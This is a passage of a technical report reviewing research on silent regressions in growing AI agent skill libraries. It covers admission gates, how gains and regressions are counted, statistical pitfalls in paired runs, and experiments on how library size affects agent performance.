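# Silent regression in growing agent skill libraries: why added skills break earlier behaviour and how admission gates try to catch it

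## What agent skills are and what counts as a regression

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it reads the current state, chooses an action such as a search or a file edit, and reads the result. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions and controls which text the model can see (its context). This setup alone keeps nothing between tasks, so an agent that has worked out how to read an awkward table in a Treasury report has to work it out again the next time. One remedy is to give the agent skills, which are reusable written procedures, sometimes with code, that it can load into its context when a task needs them. An agent's skill library is the set of skills available to it at a given time.

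Many skill libraries now grow without a person writing the entries. A new skill can fix the tasks that prompted it but make the agent fail others that it used to complete. This is a silent regression if the checks made when the skill is added miss the failures. Research on changing libraries is young. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers up to May 2026, of which two date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from 2026.

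### What a skill contains

The word "skill" covers several kinds of artefact. In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a skill by four parts: an applicability condition (when it suits the situation and goal), a policy (what to do), a termination condition (when to stop) and a callable interface (a name, with inputs and outputs). A skill differs from a tool, which is a single operation with no decisions inside it; from a plan, which is used for one task and then discarded; and from ordinary memory, which records what happened rather than how to act.

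In practice, a skill is often just a folder. Anthropic published its Agent Skills format as an open standard in December 2025, and the format's *Specification* requires only one file in the folder, SKILL.md. The file opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should state what the skill does and when to use it. The body follows with free-form instructions, and the specification recommends including steps, examples and common edge cases. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

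These parts reach the model at different times. At startup the harness loads the name and description of every installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). The body, ideally under 5,000 tokens, enters the context only when the agent activates the skill, and the remaining files stay on disk until a task needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a PDF skill whose main file points to separate instructions for filling in forms, which the model opens only if it has a form to fill. The skill also includes a Python script that lists a document's form fields, and the agent can run it without loading the script or the PDF into the context.

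An unused skill adds little to the model's context, but a hundred installed skills add roughly 10,000 tokens of descriptions to every task, including tasks that none of them fits. Jiang and colleagues write the applicability condition as a yes-or-no function, but in this format it is a sentence or two of prose that the model has to interpret. The format doesn't prevent the model from opening a skill on a task its author never had in mind. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) also attributes some failures to the descriptions of skills that the agent never opened.

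Some systems do not use two-stage loading. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), for example, inserts the whole library into the task prompt, which is practical because its libraries average five skills and 5,600 tokens.

### How a library grows

People still write many skills by hand, but the libraries this report covers grow from the agent's own runs, in a loop that varies little between systems. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and the harness logs each attempt step by step as a trace. A language model, sometimes the one that runs the agent, reads the traces and proposes to add, change or remove a skill. The library with that edit is the candidate, and the library in use is the incumbent. An admission gate is the rule for deciding whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. When the rule is to accept every addition, Li calls the result an "unfiltered append-only store".

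In the loop that Moll and colleagues built, a model labels every failure by its mechanism after each batch of 48 attempts. If the agent forgot a required date filter, for example, the label is "date filter omitted" rather than "wrong answer", which wouldn't suggest a remedy. The skill writer then receives the failing traces from one group, a sample of passing traces and summaries of the existing skills, and returns one edit. Each batch yields up to four candidate edits.

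The skills an agent ends up with depend as much on the program that writes them as on the evidence it is given. Tank and Nama ran an agent without skills, had an analyst model extract the recurring errors, and gave the same list of errors to three skill-writing programs. With one model and harness, one program turned the list into 23 skills and another turned it into seven. A lesson that looks sensible also may not be useful. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench results in which skills curated by people raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that models generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

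The loop is also biased toward edits that respond to failures, because failures give the writer something to fix. Tasks the agent already completes prompt few proposed edits, even though they are the only ones that can regress.

### Early libraries

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a GPT-4 agent that plays Minecraft, set the pattern for growing skill libraries. GPT-4 proposed a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and wrote a program to do it. The game ran the program, and GPT-4 used the resulting errors and messages to revise it. After each round, a separate GPT-4 call judged from the state of the game whether the task was complete. If it was, the agent added the program to the library. After four unsuccessful rounds, it moved on to another task. For each new task, the system retrieved the five stored programs whose descriptions matched best.

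Without the completion check, the number of distinct items the agent discovered fell by 73%. The check also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. It tested each new program only on the task for which GPT-4 wrote it, and the procedure Wang and colleagues describe has no step that repeats older tasks after adding a program to the library.

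They argue that the library eases catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when further training changes a network's weights. This is partly right, because adding a program leaves the older programs intact, but a new program can still push an older one out of the five that the system retrieves. The study's main measures would not have revealed this, because distinct items found, distance covered and tools unlocked are running totals, which cannot fall when an ability disappears.

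Text memories were checked even less. In *Reflexion* (2023), a model writes a reflection after a trial and adds it directly to memory. That memory usually held only one to three entries, so little could accumulate. Later methods allowed more. Moll and colleagues describe one that appends a correction note after every failed attempt, without limit, and another, ExpeL, that keeps at most 20 rules and can edit or delete them. ExpeL ranks its rules by counting the edit operations the model has proposed, which does not test whether old tasks still pass.

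*MetaReflection* (2024) was an early exception because it evaluated learned instructions on held-out tasks. The method's stated limitations include erratic results and unstable learning caused by relying on a small set of these tasks.

### Gains, regressions and the average

To find out what an edit broke, one has to run the same tasks twice with the same model and harness, once under a reference condition and once after the change. Tank and Nama sort each task into one of four outcomes:

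| | Passes after the change | Fails after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed under the reference condition** | Retained success | Regression |
| **Failed under the reference condition** | Gain | Residual failure |

The usual headline number, the change in pass rate, follows from two of the four cells. Let *N* be the number of tasks, *S* the retained successes, *G* the gains and *R* the regressions. The pass rate under the reference condition is (*S* + *R*) / *N*, and after the change it is (*S* + *G*) / *N*. Subtract the first from the second and *S* drops out:

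change in pass rate = (*G* − *R*) / *N*

The numerator, gains minus regressions, is the net effect. This identity is exact, but many pairs (*G*, *R*) give the same difference, so an average doesn't show how large *G* and *R* each are.

In an invented example, an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. One new library brings 12 gains and 2 regressions, and another brings 20 gains and 10 regressions. Both raise the pass rate to 70%, but the second breaks one in six of the tasks that used to work. If users bring each of those 60 tasks twice as often as each of the other 40, the first library is still an improvement when tasks are weighted by use (12 gains against 4 losses), but the second brings no net gain (20 against 20). This kind of weighting seems plausible because people tend to rely on an agent for the things it already does well.

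A single pair of runs can also show a regression by chance, because agents do not behave identically on every attempt. If an agent passes a task 80% of the time with or without the new skill, one pair of runs will show a regression with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and a gain with the same probability. These chance flips cancel out on average in the net effect, but they inflate the counts of both regressions and gains. Tank and Nama ran each task once per condition and did not estimate this variation, so their regression counts include an unknown amount of it.

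### Compared with what?

Studies measure regression against one of two baselines. Tank and Nama use the agent with no skills. Moll and colleagues use the library as it stood before the latest edit, and they rerun that version for each comparison because the stored results may come from older versions.

The choice changes the labels. Here are four invented tasks and a library whose latest edit turned version 8 into version 9:

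| Task | No skills | Version 8 | Version 9 | Version 9 against no skills | Version 9 against version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Fail | Regression | Regression |
| B | Fail | Pass | Fail | Residual failure | Regression |
| C | Pass | Fail | Fail | Regression | Residual failure |
| D | Pass | Fail | Pass | Retained success | Gain |

Task B is the difficult case for a growing library. An earlier skill fixed it and the latest edit broke it again, but in a comparison with no skills it looks like a task the agent could never do. Task C has the opposite problem, because the same comparison makes version 9 look responsible for a failure that an older edit caused.

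On a fixed set of tasks, with one recorded result per task and version, the net effects of all the edits sum to the net effect of the final library compared with no skills. The separate counts of gains and regressions do not add up this way. Task B adds one gain and one regression to the edit-by-edit tally, but nothing to either count in the comparison with no skills. A library could therefore break and repair many tasks along the way without those changes appearing in the final comparison.

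An operator can learn whether a skill library is worth having by comparing it with no skills. Only a comparison with the library's previous version measures what one added skill broke, and only if that skill was the only change. Tank and Nama test whole libraries of 3 to 23 skills, so their counts measure the effect of a library rather than of any single skill.

### Safeguards, and why the acceptance set wears out

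Four safeguards recur in the literature. An admission gate can score each candidate on an acceptance set, which contains tasks that were not used to write that candidate, and keep the incumbent unless the candidate scores well enough. A regression budget limits how many regressions a candidate may cause, however much it improves other results. Moll and colleagues set this limit so that a candidate may fail no more of the previously passing tasks than the incumbent does. A counterfactual removal test runs the same tasks with and without one skill to estimate that skill's effect. Rollback restores an earlier version of a skill, or of the whole library, when a problem turns up after admission.

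All of these depend on which tasks somebody chose to run, so a regression on any other task stays silent. An acceptance set also becomes less reliable with use, because each decision based on its scores makes them a worse guide to performance on other tasks.

Part of the reason is chance. Suppose an acceptance set has 50 tasks and 20 candidates are all as good as the incumbent, each passing any task with probability 0.6. Their scores will scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best of the 20 will typically score around 73%. Picking the top scorer brings no real improvement, because the candidates are equally good. The other part is that some edits help on those 50 tasks and nowhere else, and a gate that tests only those tasks will keep them. This would happen even if agents behaved identically every time. Li lists overfitting to validation data as a remaining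 weakness of systems that optimise skills in this way.

An unbiased estimate requires a final test set of tasks that neither the skill writer nor the gate ever uses. Moll and colleagues keep three separate pools of tasks. They draw acceptance tasks from the development pool, and a task that prompted an edit in one batch can help judge candidates in a later batch. They use the validation pool to choose the best version of the library from five passes through the development tasks. They score the test pool once, at the end.

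Keeping the validation and test pools separate matters in the paper's results. On MedAgentBench-v2, a benchmark of tasks on an electronic health record server, GPT-4.1 scored 7.9 points higher on the validation pool with the skill libraries it wrote for itself than with no skills (73.8% against 65.9%). On the test pool, it scored 0.2 points lower with the same libraries (70.3% against 70.5%). Selection may not fully explain the difference, because the scores are averages of three runs and the two pools contain different tasks. On the original MedAgentBench, gpt-oss-120b improved about as much on the test pool (48.2 points) as on the validation pool (49.6).

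## Paired runs with and without skills

Tank and Nama made paired runs, with and without skill libraries, on two benchmarks of office work. They used 94 hard questions from OfficeQA-Pro, a benchmark about US Treasury documents where answers count as correct if they are within about one percent of the true value. They also used 392 tasks from SpreadsheetBench, where the agent edits a workbook from an Excel forum and a grader compares certain cells with the expected values.

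The experiment used three pairs of harness and model: OpenCode with MiniMax-M2.7, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each pair attempted all 486 tasks once without skills and once with each of three libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs. Three skill-writing programs produced the libraries from the same list of errors. Anthropic's program runs the agent with and without each draft and keeps only skills that improved a run. OpenAI's program writes its skills in one pass and checks only the structure of the files. Tank and Nama wrote the third program, which looks for an existing skill to update before it adds a new one, and revises each draft against a checklist.

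The errors came from the agents' own runs on these benchmarks, and Tank and Nama describe no separate tasks for the final comparison. The libraries would probably help less on new tasks.

### What the libraries fixed and broke

Two benchmarks, three pairs and three libraries give 18 comparisons with the agent that had no skills. Across these comparisons there were 553 gains and 324 regressions, so the regressions cancelled 59% of the gains. Each comparison had between 2 and 41 regressions. A task is counted once for each library that broke it, so fewer than 324 different tasks regressed. The proportions were similar on the two benchmarks, with 122 gains and 81 regressions on OfficeQA-Pro and 431 gains and 243 regressions on SpreadsheetBench.

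Ranking libraries by their gains can give the wrong order. These are the results for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on OfficeQA-Pro:

| Program that wrote the library | Gains | Regressions | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Tank and Nama's | 11 | 4 | +7 |
| OpenAI's | 12 | 7 | +5 |

The library with the most gains also broke the most tasks, which left it with the lowest net effect. The differences are only a few tasks out of 94, so the table doesn't show which program is better.

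Tank and Nama claim more broadly in their abstract that the best libraries win mainly by causing fewer regressions, but their results only partly support this. With MiniMax-M2.7 on SpreadsheetBench, the best library had 62 gains and 35 regressions, and the runner-up had 48 and 39. The best library's net gain was therefore 18 tasks larger, with 14 from extra gains and 4 from fewer regressions.

### Testing the net effect

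Tank and Nama tested each net effect with the exact McNemar test, which uses only the tasks whose result changed (the discordant pairs). If a library makes no difference, a changed result is as likely to be a gain as a regression, so the number of regressions should have the same distribution as the number of heads in that many fair coin tosses.

In the table above, 12 results changed with the library from Anthropic's program, and 2 of them were regressions. The probability of two or fewer heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin is (1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096, or 1.9%. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives *p* = 0.039. The same calculation gives *p* = 0.359 for the library from OpenAI's program, where 7 of the 19 changed results were regressions.

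Five of the 18 comparisons have p-values below 0.05, but 18 tests at that threshold would produce about one false positive on average even if no library had any effect. Tank and Nama applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests (0.05 / 18 = 0.0028), and three results remained significant. All three come from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on SpreadsheetBench, where the libraries had net effects of +43, +43 and +47 tasks. These comparisons share a single run without skills, so they are not independent confirmations, though a net gain of 43 tasks is too large for one unlucky baseline to explain.

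The McNemar test does not show whether the individual regressions are real. On SpreadsheetBench, MiniMax-M2.7 had 45 gains and 41 regressions with the library from OpenAI's program (*p* = 0.747). A library that truly fixed 45 tasks and broke 41 would give this result, but so would a library that had no effect, if the agent's results vary from run to run.

### Three proposed mechanisms

To find out why tasks regressed, one of the authors compared the traces with and without skills for all 81 regressions on OfficeQA-Pro. The coder recorded whether the agent had opened a skill, where the two attempts first diverged, and whether the same task changed in the same way under another library. The resulting labels differ a good deal between the three pairs:

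| Assigned cause | MiniMax-M2.7 | GPT-5.4-mini | Sonnet 4.6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened skill led to the wrong input | 23 | 34 | 2 | 59 |
| Description alone changed the behaviour | 5 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| Wrong input and a missing check | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Tank and Nama call the most common cause "grounding displacement", in which the agent follows a skill's procedure to the wrong table, year or definition on a task where it had previously found the right one. For question UID0025, the agent had to find the difference between US public-works spending in 1934 and in 1946. Without skills, the MiniMax agent read 549 and 407 (in millions of dollars) and correctly answered 142. With the library from Anthropic's program, it opened two skills, read 949 instead of 549, and subtracted correctly to get 542.

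For the second cause, Tank and Nama propose that skill descriptions can change behaviour just by being in the context, even if the agent never opens a skill. They call this "skill-description osmosis". In question UID0096, the task is to calculate a moving average of a customs-duty rate, and the correct answer is 37.7%. Sonnet 4.6 answered 37.708% without skills and 38.757% with each of the three libraries, though it never opened a skill. Tank and Nama argue that the word "revised", which recurs in the libraries' descriptions, pushed the agent towards a revised version of the figure.

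The three identical wrong answers share one baseline run, which makes them weaker evidence than three separate comparisons would be. Suppose the agent without skills gets this question right one time in four. A pass followed by three failures then has a probability of 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 11%, even if the descriptions do nothing. The failures may well agree to three decimals, because the same misreading leads to the same number. Repeating the run without skills a few times would show whether the agent normally gets the question right. The question also counts three times among the 14 regressions in this category, once for each library.

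If skill descriptions themselves have a harmful effect, a safeguard that only controls which skills the agent opens would not remove it. Tank and Nama suggest testing for this effect directly with three conditions: no library, descriptions only, and descriptions with bodies available.

Skill descriptions may also help, even when the agent never opens a skill. On SpreadsheetBench, MiniMax-M2.7 opened a skill on only 5 to 14% of tasks. Each library still brought 45 to 62 gains, and the agent had opened no skill in 84 to 93% of them. GPT-5.4-mini opened skills on at most 1% of tasks and still had 28 to 30 gains per library. Tank and Nama conclude that descriptions help more often than they harm, since these gains far outnumber the 70 spreadsheet regressions they attribute to descriptions.

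That comparison counts every gain without an opened skill, but counts a regression only if there was some further sign that a description was responsible. Without that requirement, the contrast shrinks to 243 gains and 188 regressions for the two pairs together, most of them on tasks where the agent opened no skill. The best evidence that descriptions help comes from the MiniMax library with 62 gains and 35 regressions, because 52 of those gains came without an opened skill. Its *p*-value of 0.008 is not significant after correction for 18 tests.

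In the third mechanism, "verification displacement", a skill's procedure replaces a check the agent would otherwise have made on its answer. This mechanism has the least support, because none of the 81 regressions has it as the only cause and the three mixed cases also involve a wrong input. The clearest illustration is question UID0086, which asks for an absolute percentage change. The correct answer is 4.815, and the agent answered +4.815 without skills and −4.816 with them. Rereading the question could have caught the wrong sign, but the coder classified the case under wrong inputs.

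### Errors in the spreadsheet grader

Tank and Nama also draw on SpreadsheetBench for evidence about checking, but the grader there marked correct formulas wrong when it could not compute them, because its software does not support some modern Excel functions. In task 10452, GPT-5.4-mini without skills used an older lookup formula and passed all nine cells. With a skill library, it used the AGGREGATE function and passed none, although a full spreadsheet program evaluates that formula correctly.

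The coder attributed 32 of the 243 spreadsheet regressions to this fault and classified another 95 as "other". In a wider check, Tank and Nama used a full spreadsheet engine to recalculate 663 failed runs that had used a library and had a formula in the graded cells. The answer was correct in 226 of them. Correcting these results raised GPT-5.4-mini's pass rates with skills from about 67% to between 78 and 79%. The published correction covers only runs with skills, so it doesn't provide a corrected net effect.

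The agents did nothing differently in the second grading, so the 226 recovered answers show that the grader needed repair. Tank and Nama present these answers as evidence that skills should include checks that the agent can run on its output, but the regrading provides little evidence of what a better skill would have achieved.

### Regressions without any change

A larger problem affects all 324 regressions: with one run per condition, the counts include changes that happened by chance. Let *p* be the probability that an agent passes a task without skills and *q* the probability that it passes with them. If the two runs are independent, the task contributes on average:

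- regressions: *p*(1 − *q*)
- gains: (1 − *p*)*q*

Expected gains minus expected regressions equal *q* − *p*, so single runs give an unbiased estimate of the net effect. The separate counts, however, include chance differences between runs. If the library changes nothing, *q* equals *p*, but each task still contributes *p*(1 − *p*) expected regressions and as many expected gains. For 60 such tasks with *p* = 0.5, one run of each with skills and one without would produce about 15 gains and 15 regressions. The agent would appear to have lost half of the roughly 30 tasks it solved without skills.

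The size of this effect depends on how pass probabilities vary across tasks. If the agent always passes 30 of the 60 tasks and always fails the other 30, the average is still 50%, but no result changes by chance. For an average pass rate *P* on *N* tasks, the maximum expected number of chance regressions is *N* × *P*(1 − *P*), which occurs when all tasks have the same pass probability. MiniMax-M2.7 passed 51.1% of the 94 OfficeQA-Pro questions without skills, so its maximum is about 23. With its three libraries, it had 6, 12 and 13 regressions.

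All 18 comparisons had fewer regressions than the ceiling calculated this way, so the counts alone can't establish how many of the 324 regressions the libraries caused. Chance probably explains fewer than the ceiling allows, because real tasks differ in difficulty, but Tank and Nama did not measure how many were due to chance.

The control needed here is to run the unchanged agent twice on the same tasks and count gains and regressions as if the second run had used a new library. GPT-5.4-mini's runs on SpreadsheetBench come close to this, because the model almost never opened a skill. Its runs with a library differed from the baseline in little more than the skill descriptions, yet each comparison still showed 23 to 27 regressions and 28 to 30 gains. The descriptions may have caused some of these changes, and some are grader errors, but chance would also produce this pattern.

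Subtracting the control's count from the library's count gives only a rough estimate of the harm. The expected difference is the sum of *p*(*p* − *q*) over all tasks, where *p* is a task's pass rate without the library and *q* is its pass rate with it. A task whose pass rate falls from 80% to 60% adds 0.16 to the sum, while one that rises from 50% to 90% subtracts 0.20. A library that makes many unreliable tasks more reliable can therefore show fewer regressions than the control even if it lowers the pass rate on other tasks.

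Running each task several times under both conditions avoids this problem, because the evaluator can then estimate *p* and *q* separately. But judging a single task this way takes many runs, about 80 per condition to detect a fall from 80% to 60% with 80% reliability. Chance also affects decisions about whether to admit a new skill, which the section "Statistical analysis and simulation of gate errors" covers.

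### What other studies find

Four other studies use paired runs. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested one model-written skill for each of four kinds of data work. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, tested 98 public skills for software engineering, with ten tasks for each. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, paired 87 tasks from eight fields with curated skills, which people had selected for the task. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, used earlier versions of the last two benchmarks to collect failures and explain them. Their designs differ in ways that affect what they can detect:

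| Study | How a skill reaches the model | Runs per task and condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank and Nama | Descriptions always, bodies when the agent opens them | 1 | 553 gains, 324 regressions |
| Huang | Full text in every prompt | 3, majority vote | Pass rate 68.3% without skills, 67.5% with |
| Han and colleagues | A command loads the full skill at the start | 1 | 76.6% of checks passed without skills, 76.9% with |
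| Li and colleagues | The agent finds and opens skills | 3 | Pass rate 33.9% without skills, 50.5% with |
| Dong and colleagues | The agent may open the skill on offer | 1 | 125 failures, no estimate of their frequency |

Huang's study comes closest to separating real regressions from chance. It covers 56 tasks and nine model configurations, which gives 504 pairs. The models answered in a single step without tools, so the results concern the text of a skill rather than a full agent. Adding skills changed 19 pairs from fail to pass and 23 from pass to fail (*p* = 0.644).

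We can use the repeated runs to estimate how many of these changes would happen by chance. Across the main experiment, the three runs disagreed in 6.6% of cases. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, three independent runs disagree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is three times the rate of regressions expected by chance, *p*(1 − *p*). The chance rate is therefore about 2.2%, or 11 of the 504 pairs, and taking a majority of three runs can only lower it. The counts of 19 and 23 are both well above this, so randomness between identical runs probably does not explain all the changes.

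The content of the skills does not seem to explain these changes either. Huang also tested a text of the same length and format about setting up office supplies, unrelated to any of the tasks. It fixed 14 pairs and broke 21, almost as many as the data-science skills did. Inserting any long text into a prompt may be enough to change some borderline results. To attribute a regression to a skill's advice, an evaluator therefore needs an irrelevant text as a second control, besides the repeated run.

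Li and colleagues found that 13 of the 87 tasks had a lower pass rate with curated skills than without. This is weak evidence of harm. Each task's rate combines three runs in each of 18 configurations, or 54 runs per condition, and the largest fall was 7.4 percentage points, or four runs, which can easily arise by chance. But averaging over 18 configurations could also hide a large regression in just one of them.

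### Average effects and the source of the skills

Han and colleagues had the agent use each skill explicitly and still found almost no average effect. They scored each solution by the fraction of checks it passed, so a result could change by degrees. The score did not change in 69% of their 3,920 pairs. It changed by at least 50 points in 240 pairs, but these 118 losses and 122 gains nearly cancelled out in the average.

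An unchanged score can also mean different things. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Gain* that 39 of the 49 skills in the first version of this benchmark brought no gain. For 24 of them, the agent passed every task with or without the skill, so it may not have needed the skill. For the other 15, it had the same imperfect pass rate both times, so the skill failed to supply what the agent lacked.

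To classify each skill, Han and colleagues took the ten differences between its paired scores (averaged over four configurations) and calculated how often randomly flipping their signs would give an average at least as far from zero. At a threshold of 0.05, four skills were helpful, two were harmful and 92 had no detectable effect. If none of the 98 skills had any effect, up to about five would still cross the threshold by chance, and Han and colleagues do not report a correction for this.

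A skill about Python's asyncio library lowered the score by 17 points on average, and by 16 to 19 points in each of the four configurations, which makes the harm hard to dismiss. The other skill classed as harmful, for Grafana dashboards, lowered the score by 3 points on average but raised it slightly in one configuration, so it could be a false positive.

Han and colleagues also conclude that a skill's usefulness depends on the configuration. With the same model, Kimi-K2.6, the measured effect of 40 of the 98 skills changed sign when they switched the harness from Codex to Claude Code. Their conclusion is plausible, but random variation would also flip many signs if the skills had little real effect, and one run per condition is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

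Curated skills are the exception to these small averages. Li and colleagues found an average improvement of 16.6 percentage points, and all 18 configurations improved. For skills that an agent writes for itself, Jiang and colleagues reported the 1.3-point average loss from the first version of this benchmark, where only one of five configurations improved. The current version gives larger losses on the three configurations that Li and colleagues tested in this way:

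| Harness and model | Change with self-written skills (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | −11.5 |

On the same configurations, curated skills added 18 to 25 points. The tasks and models changed between versions, so the larger losses do not show that self-written skills have become worse.

These losses also don't directly apply to libraries that grow from experience, because the agent in this test wrote its skills before attempting the task and had no failures to learn from. Li and colleagues attribute the losses partly to wrong content, but also to skills the agent never found afterwards and to the effort it spent writing them. Tank and Nama's programs started from recorded errors, and all 18 of their net effects were positive, though most were small and the errors came from the same benchmarks.

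### Relevant skills with the wrong details

The studies agree most closely on what a harmful skill looks like. In the cases they trace, the skill usually fits the subject of the task but contains a detail that conflicts with the task.

In one of Huang's tasks, the model had to fill in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". The skill's reference notes contain advice to copy the previous value for numbers and write "UNKNOWN" for text. The model followed the notes and failed when Huang included them, and passed when he left them out. In one of Han and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to write four workflow files under a folder called ci/. The skill had a suitable template, but its first line gave a different folder, and the agent put the files there. The agent passed all 16 checks without the skill but failed 14 of them with it. It also put files in the wrong folder in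 two other tasks for the same reason, so this was probably not an isolated accident.

Dong and colleagues give a similar spreadsheet case, where the task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill under test, the agent did not multiply by 100, so its values were 100 times too small. In a comparison run without that skill, it did.

Both software studies found misplaced files. Dong and colleagues attribute 24 of their 125 failures to them. Han and colleagues found a missing or misplaced file in 39 of the 118 pairs where the score was at least 50 points lower with the skill, and the error was always in the run with the skill. But they had selected these pairs because the run with the skill did much worse, so the one-sided result is weaker evidence than it seems. A fair comparison would include the 122 pairs where the score rose by at least 50 points, since the run without the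 skill may have misplaced files just as often there.

Dong and colleagues report that 86 of the 125 failures (69%) were faults in carrying out the task, such as a wrong formula or a missing option. Only 38 of the 125 cases compare a skill with no skills, and 17 of those (45%) were faults in carrying out the task. In the other 87, the agent failed with one skill and passed with a different one, so they are not regressions relative to no skills. Dong and colleagues narrowed 70 candidates to the 38 by removing duplicates, cases with too little evidence and cases that the automatic checks had probably misjudged. They used single runs, so some of the 38 may still be chance failures.

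They also found that only 2 of the 125 failures came from a skill that did not suit the task. Their design made such failures rare, because they offered the agent only curated skills and public skills with very similar descriptions. A library with hundreds of entries gives an agent many more chances to choose the wrong skill (see "Experiments that vary the size of the library").

To resolve conflicts between the details of a skill and those of a task, Huang added a sentence after each skill telling the model that the task takes priority. This recovered 12 of the 23 pairs that the skills had broken, but it also caused 8 new failures among pairs that had passed both with and without skills, and undid 4 of the gains the skills had produced. Most of the new failures were format errors, which suggests that the sentence also weakened useful parts of the skills. The overall pass rate rose from 67.5%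 to 68.7%, a difference that chance could explain.

Adding more checks to skills, as Tank and Nama recommend, uses extra tokens and time, which pass rates do not measure. Dong and colleagues identified 182 cases in which the agent passed with a skill but used more tokens and more time than in a comparison run, with at least one of the two more than doubling. The most common cause, in 67 cases, was excessive testing and checking after the agent had produced its main result.

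## Experiments that vary the size of the library

When a skill library grows, the agent has more descriptions to read and more skills to choose from, so an old skill can stop working even though nobody has edited it. Researchers study this by keeping the tasks fixed and adding distractors, which are skills the tasks don't need. Their results look contradictory. In one study, agents' scores fell by 21 percentage points when the library grew to 202 skills, but in another, agents did no worse with 100 skills than with five.

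### From a few helpful skills to 202

Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, started with 88 tasks from SkillsBench, each of which comes with one to seven skills supplied by its author. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and kept a task for a model only if each of its skills, used alone, raised that model's pass rate by at least 4 percentage points over no skills. This left 21 tasks for Haiku and 17 for Sonnet. They then compared a library of only the helpful skills with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills that also contained them. The largest library combined the skills for all 88 tasks, so every distractor in it had been written to help with another task.

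The pass rate fell by 8 percentage points with 52 skills, 14 with 102 and 21 with 202 (95% interval 15 to 27). Song and Wei write the last figure as "21%", but it is a difference in percentage points. Their results imply that the pass rate fell from roughly 47% to 27%, so the agents lost about two fifths of their successes.

A critical review of skill evaluation, *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), calls this a conditional case study rather than an estimate of how much a larger library typically lowers performance. The experiment includes only tasks where skills help, so it leaves out tasks where there is no benefit to lose. Selecting tasks this way may also exaggerate the loss. Some skills will clear a 4-point threshold by luck, and if the runs used for selection also counted towards the baseline, part of the later fall is a return to the normal pass rate.

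### Splitting the loss in two

Song and Wei propose two explanations. In skill shadowing, other skills distract the agent from the helpful ones (the name comes from programming, where one variable can hide another). In context overhead, the longer list of descriptions makes the agent perform worse even when it opens the right skills.

To separate the two effects, they sorted the runs by which skills the agent opened. These are the results for both models together:

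| What the agent opened | Share of runs, helpful skills only | Pass rate | Share of runs, 202 skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helpful skills | 88.0% | 52% | 52.6% | 45% |
| No skill | 12.0% | 12% | 38.5% | 7% |
| At least one distractor | 0% | – | 8.9% | 9% |

Let *S* be a share and *R* a pass rate with the small library, and *s* and *r* the same quantities with the full library. The subscript h stands for runs with only helpful skills, n for runs with no skill, and x for runs with at least one distractor. The overall pass rates are:

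- small library: *S*ₕ*R*ₕ + *S*ₙ*R*ₙ
- full library: *s*ₕ*r*ₕ + *s*ₙ*r*ₙ + *s*ₓ*r*ₓ

The difference between them splits exactly into two parts:

- context overhead: *S*ₕ(*R*ₕ − *r*ₕ) + *S*ₙ(*R*ₙ − *r*ₙ)
- skill shadowing: (*S*ₕ − *s*ₕ)*r*ₕ + (*S*ₙ − *s*ₙ)*r*ₙ − *s*ₓ*r*ₓ

The first part keeps the agent's choices as they were with the small library and changes only the pass rates. From the table, this is 0.88 × 0.07 + 0.12 × 0.05, or about 7 points. The second part keeps the pass rates of the full library and changes only the choices. This is 0.354 × 0.45 − 0.265 × 0.07 − 0.089 × 0.09, or about 13 points (14 in the paper, which uses unrounded figures).

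Song and Wei also derive an upper bound for each effect. Context overhead is a weighted average of two falls in pass rate, so it can't exceed the larger of them:

context overhead ≤ max(*R*ₕ − *r*ₕ, *R*ₙ − *r*ₙ)

Shadowing can't exceed the total shift in choices multiplied by the most that a changed choice can matter:

|shadowing| ≤ (|*S*ₕ − *s*ₕ| + |*S*ₙ − *s*ₙ|) × max(|*r*ₕ − *r*ₓ|, |*r*ₙ − *r*ₓ|)

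With 202 skills, the estimated bounds are 7 points for the effect of context overhead and 24 points for the effect of shadowing. Song and Wei argue that a small bound shows that an effect is small, rather than hidden by noise. But they estimate the bound from the same runs, and the 95% interval for the context overhead bound reaches 34 points.

### Which effect was larger

Song and Wei conclude that shadowing is the main problem, because it accounts for about two thirds of the loss and its interval excludes zero (6 to 26 points). The interval for context overhead runs from −13 to 25 points, which is compatible with no effect but also with one larger than shadowing. The results for the separate models weaken the conclusion further:

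| Loss with 202 skills (points) | Context overhead | Skill shadowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Both models pooled | 7 | 14 | 21 |

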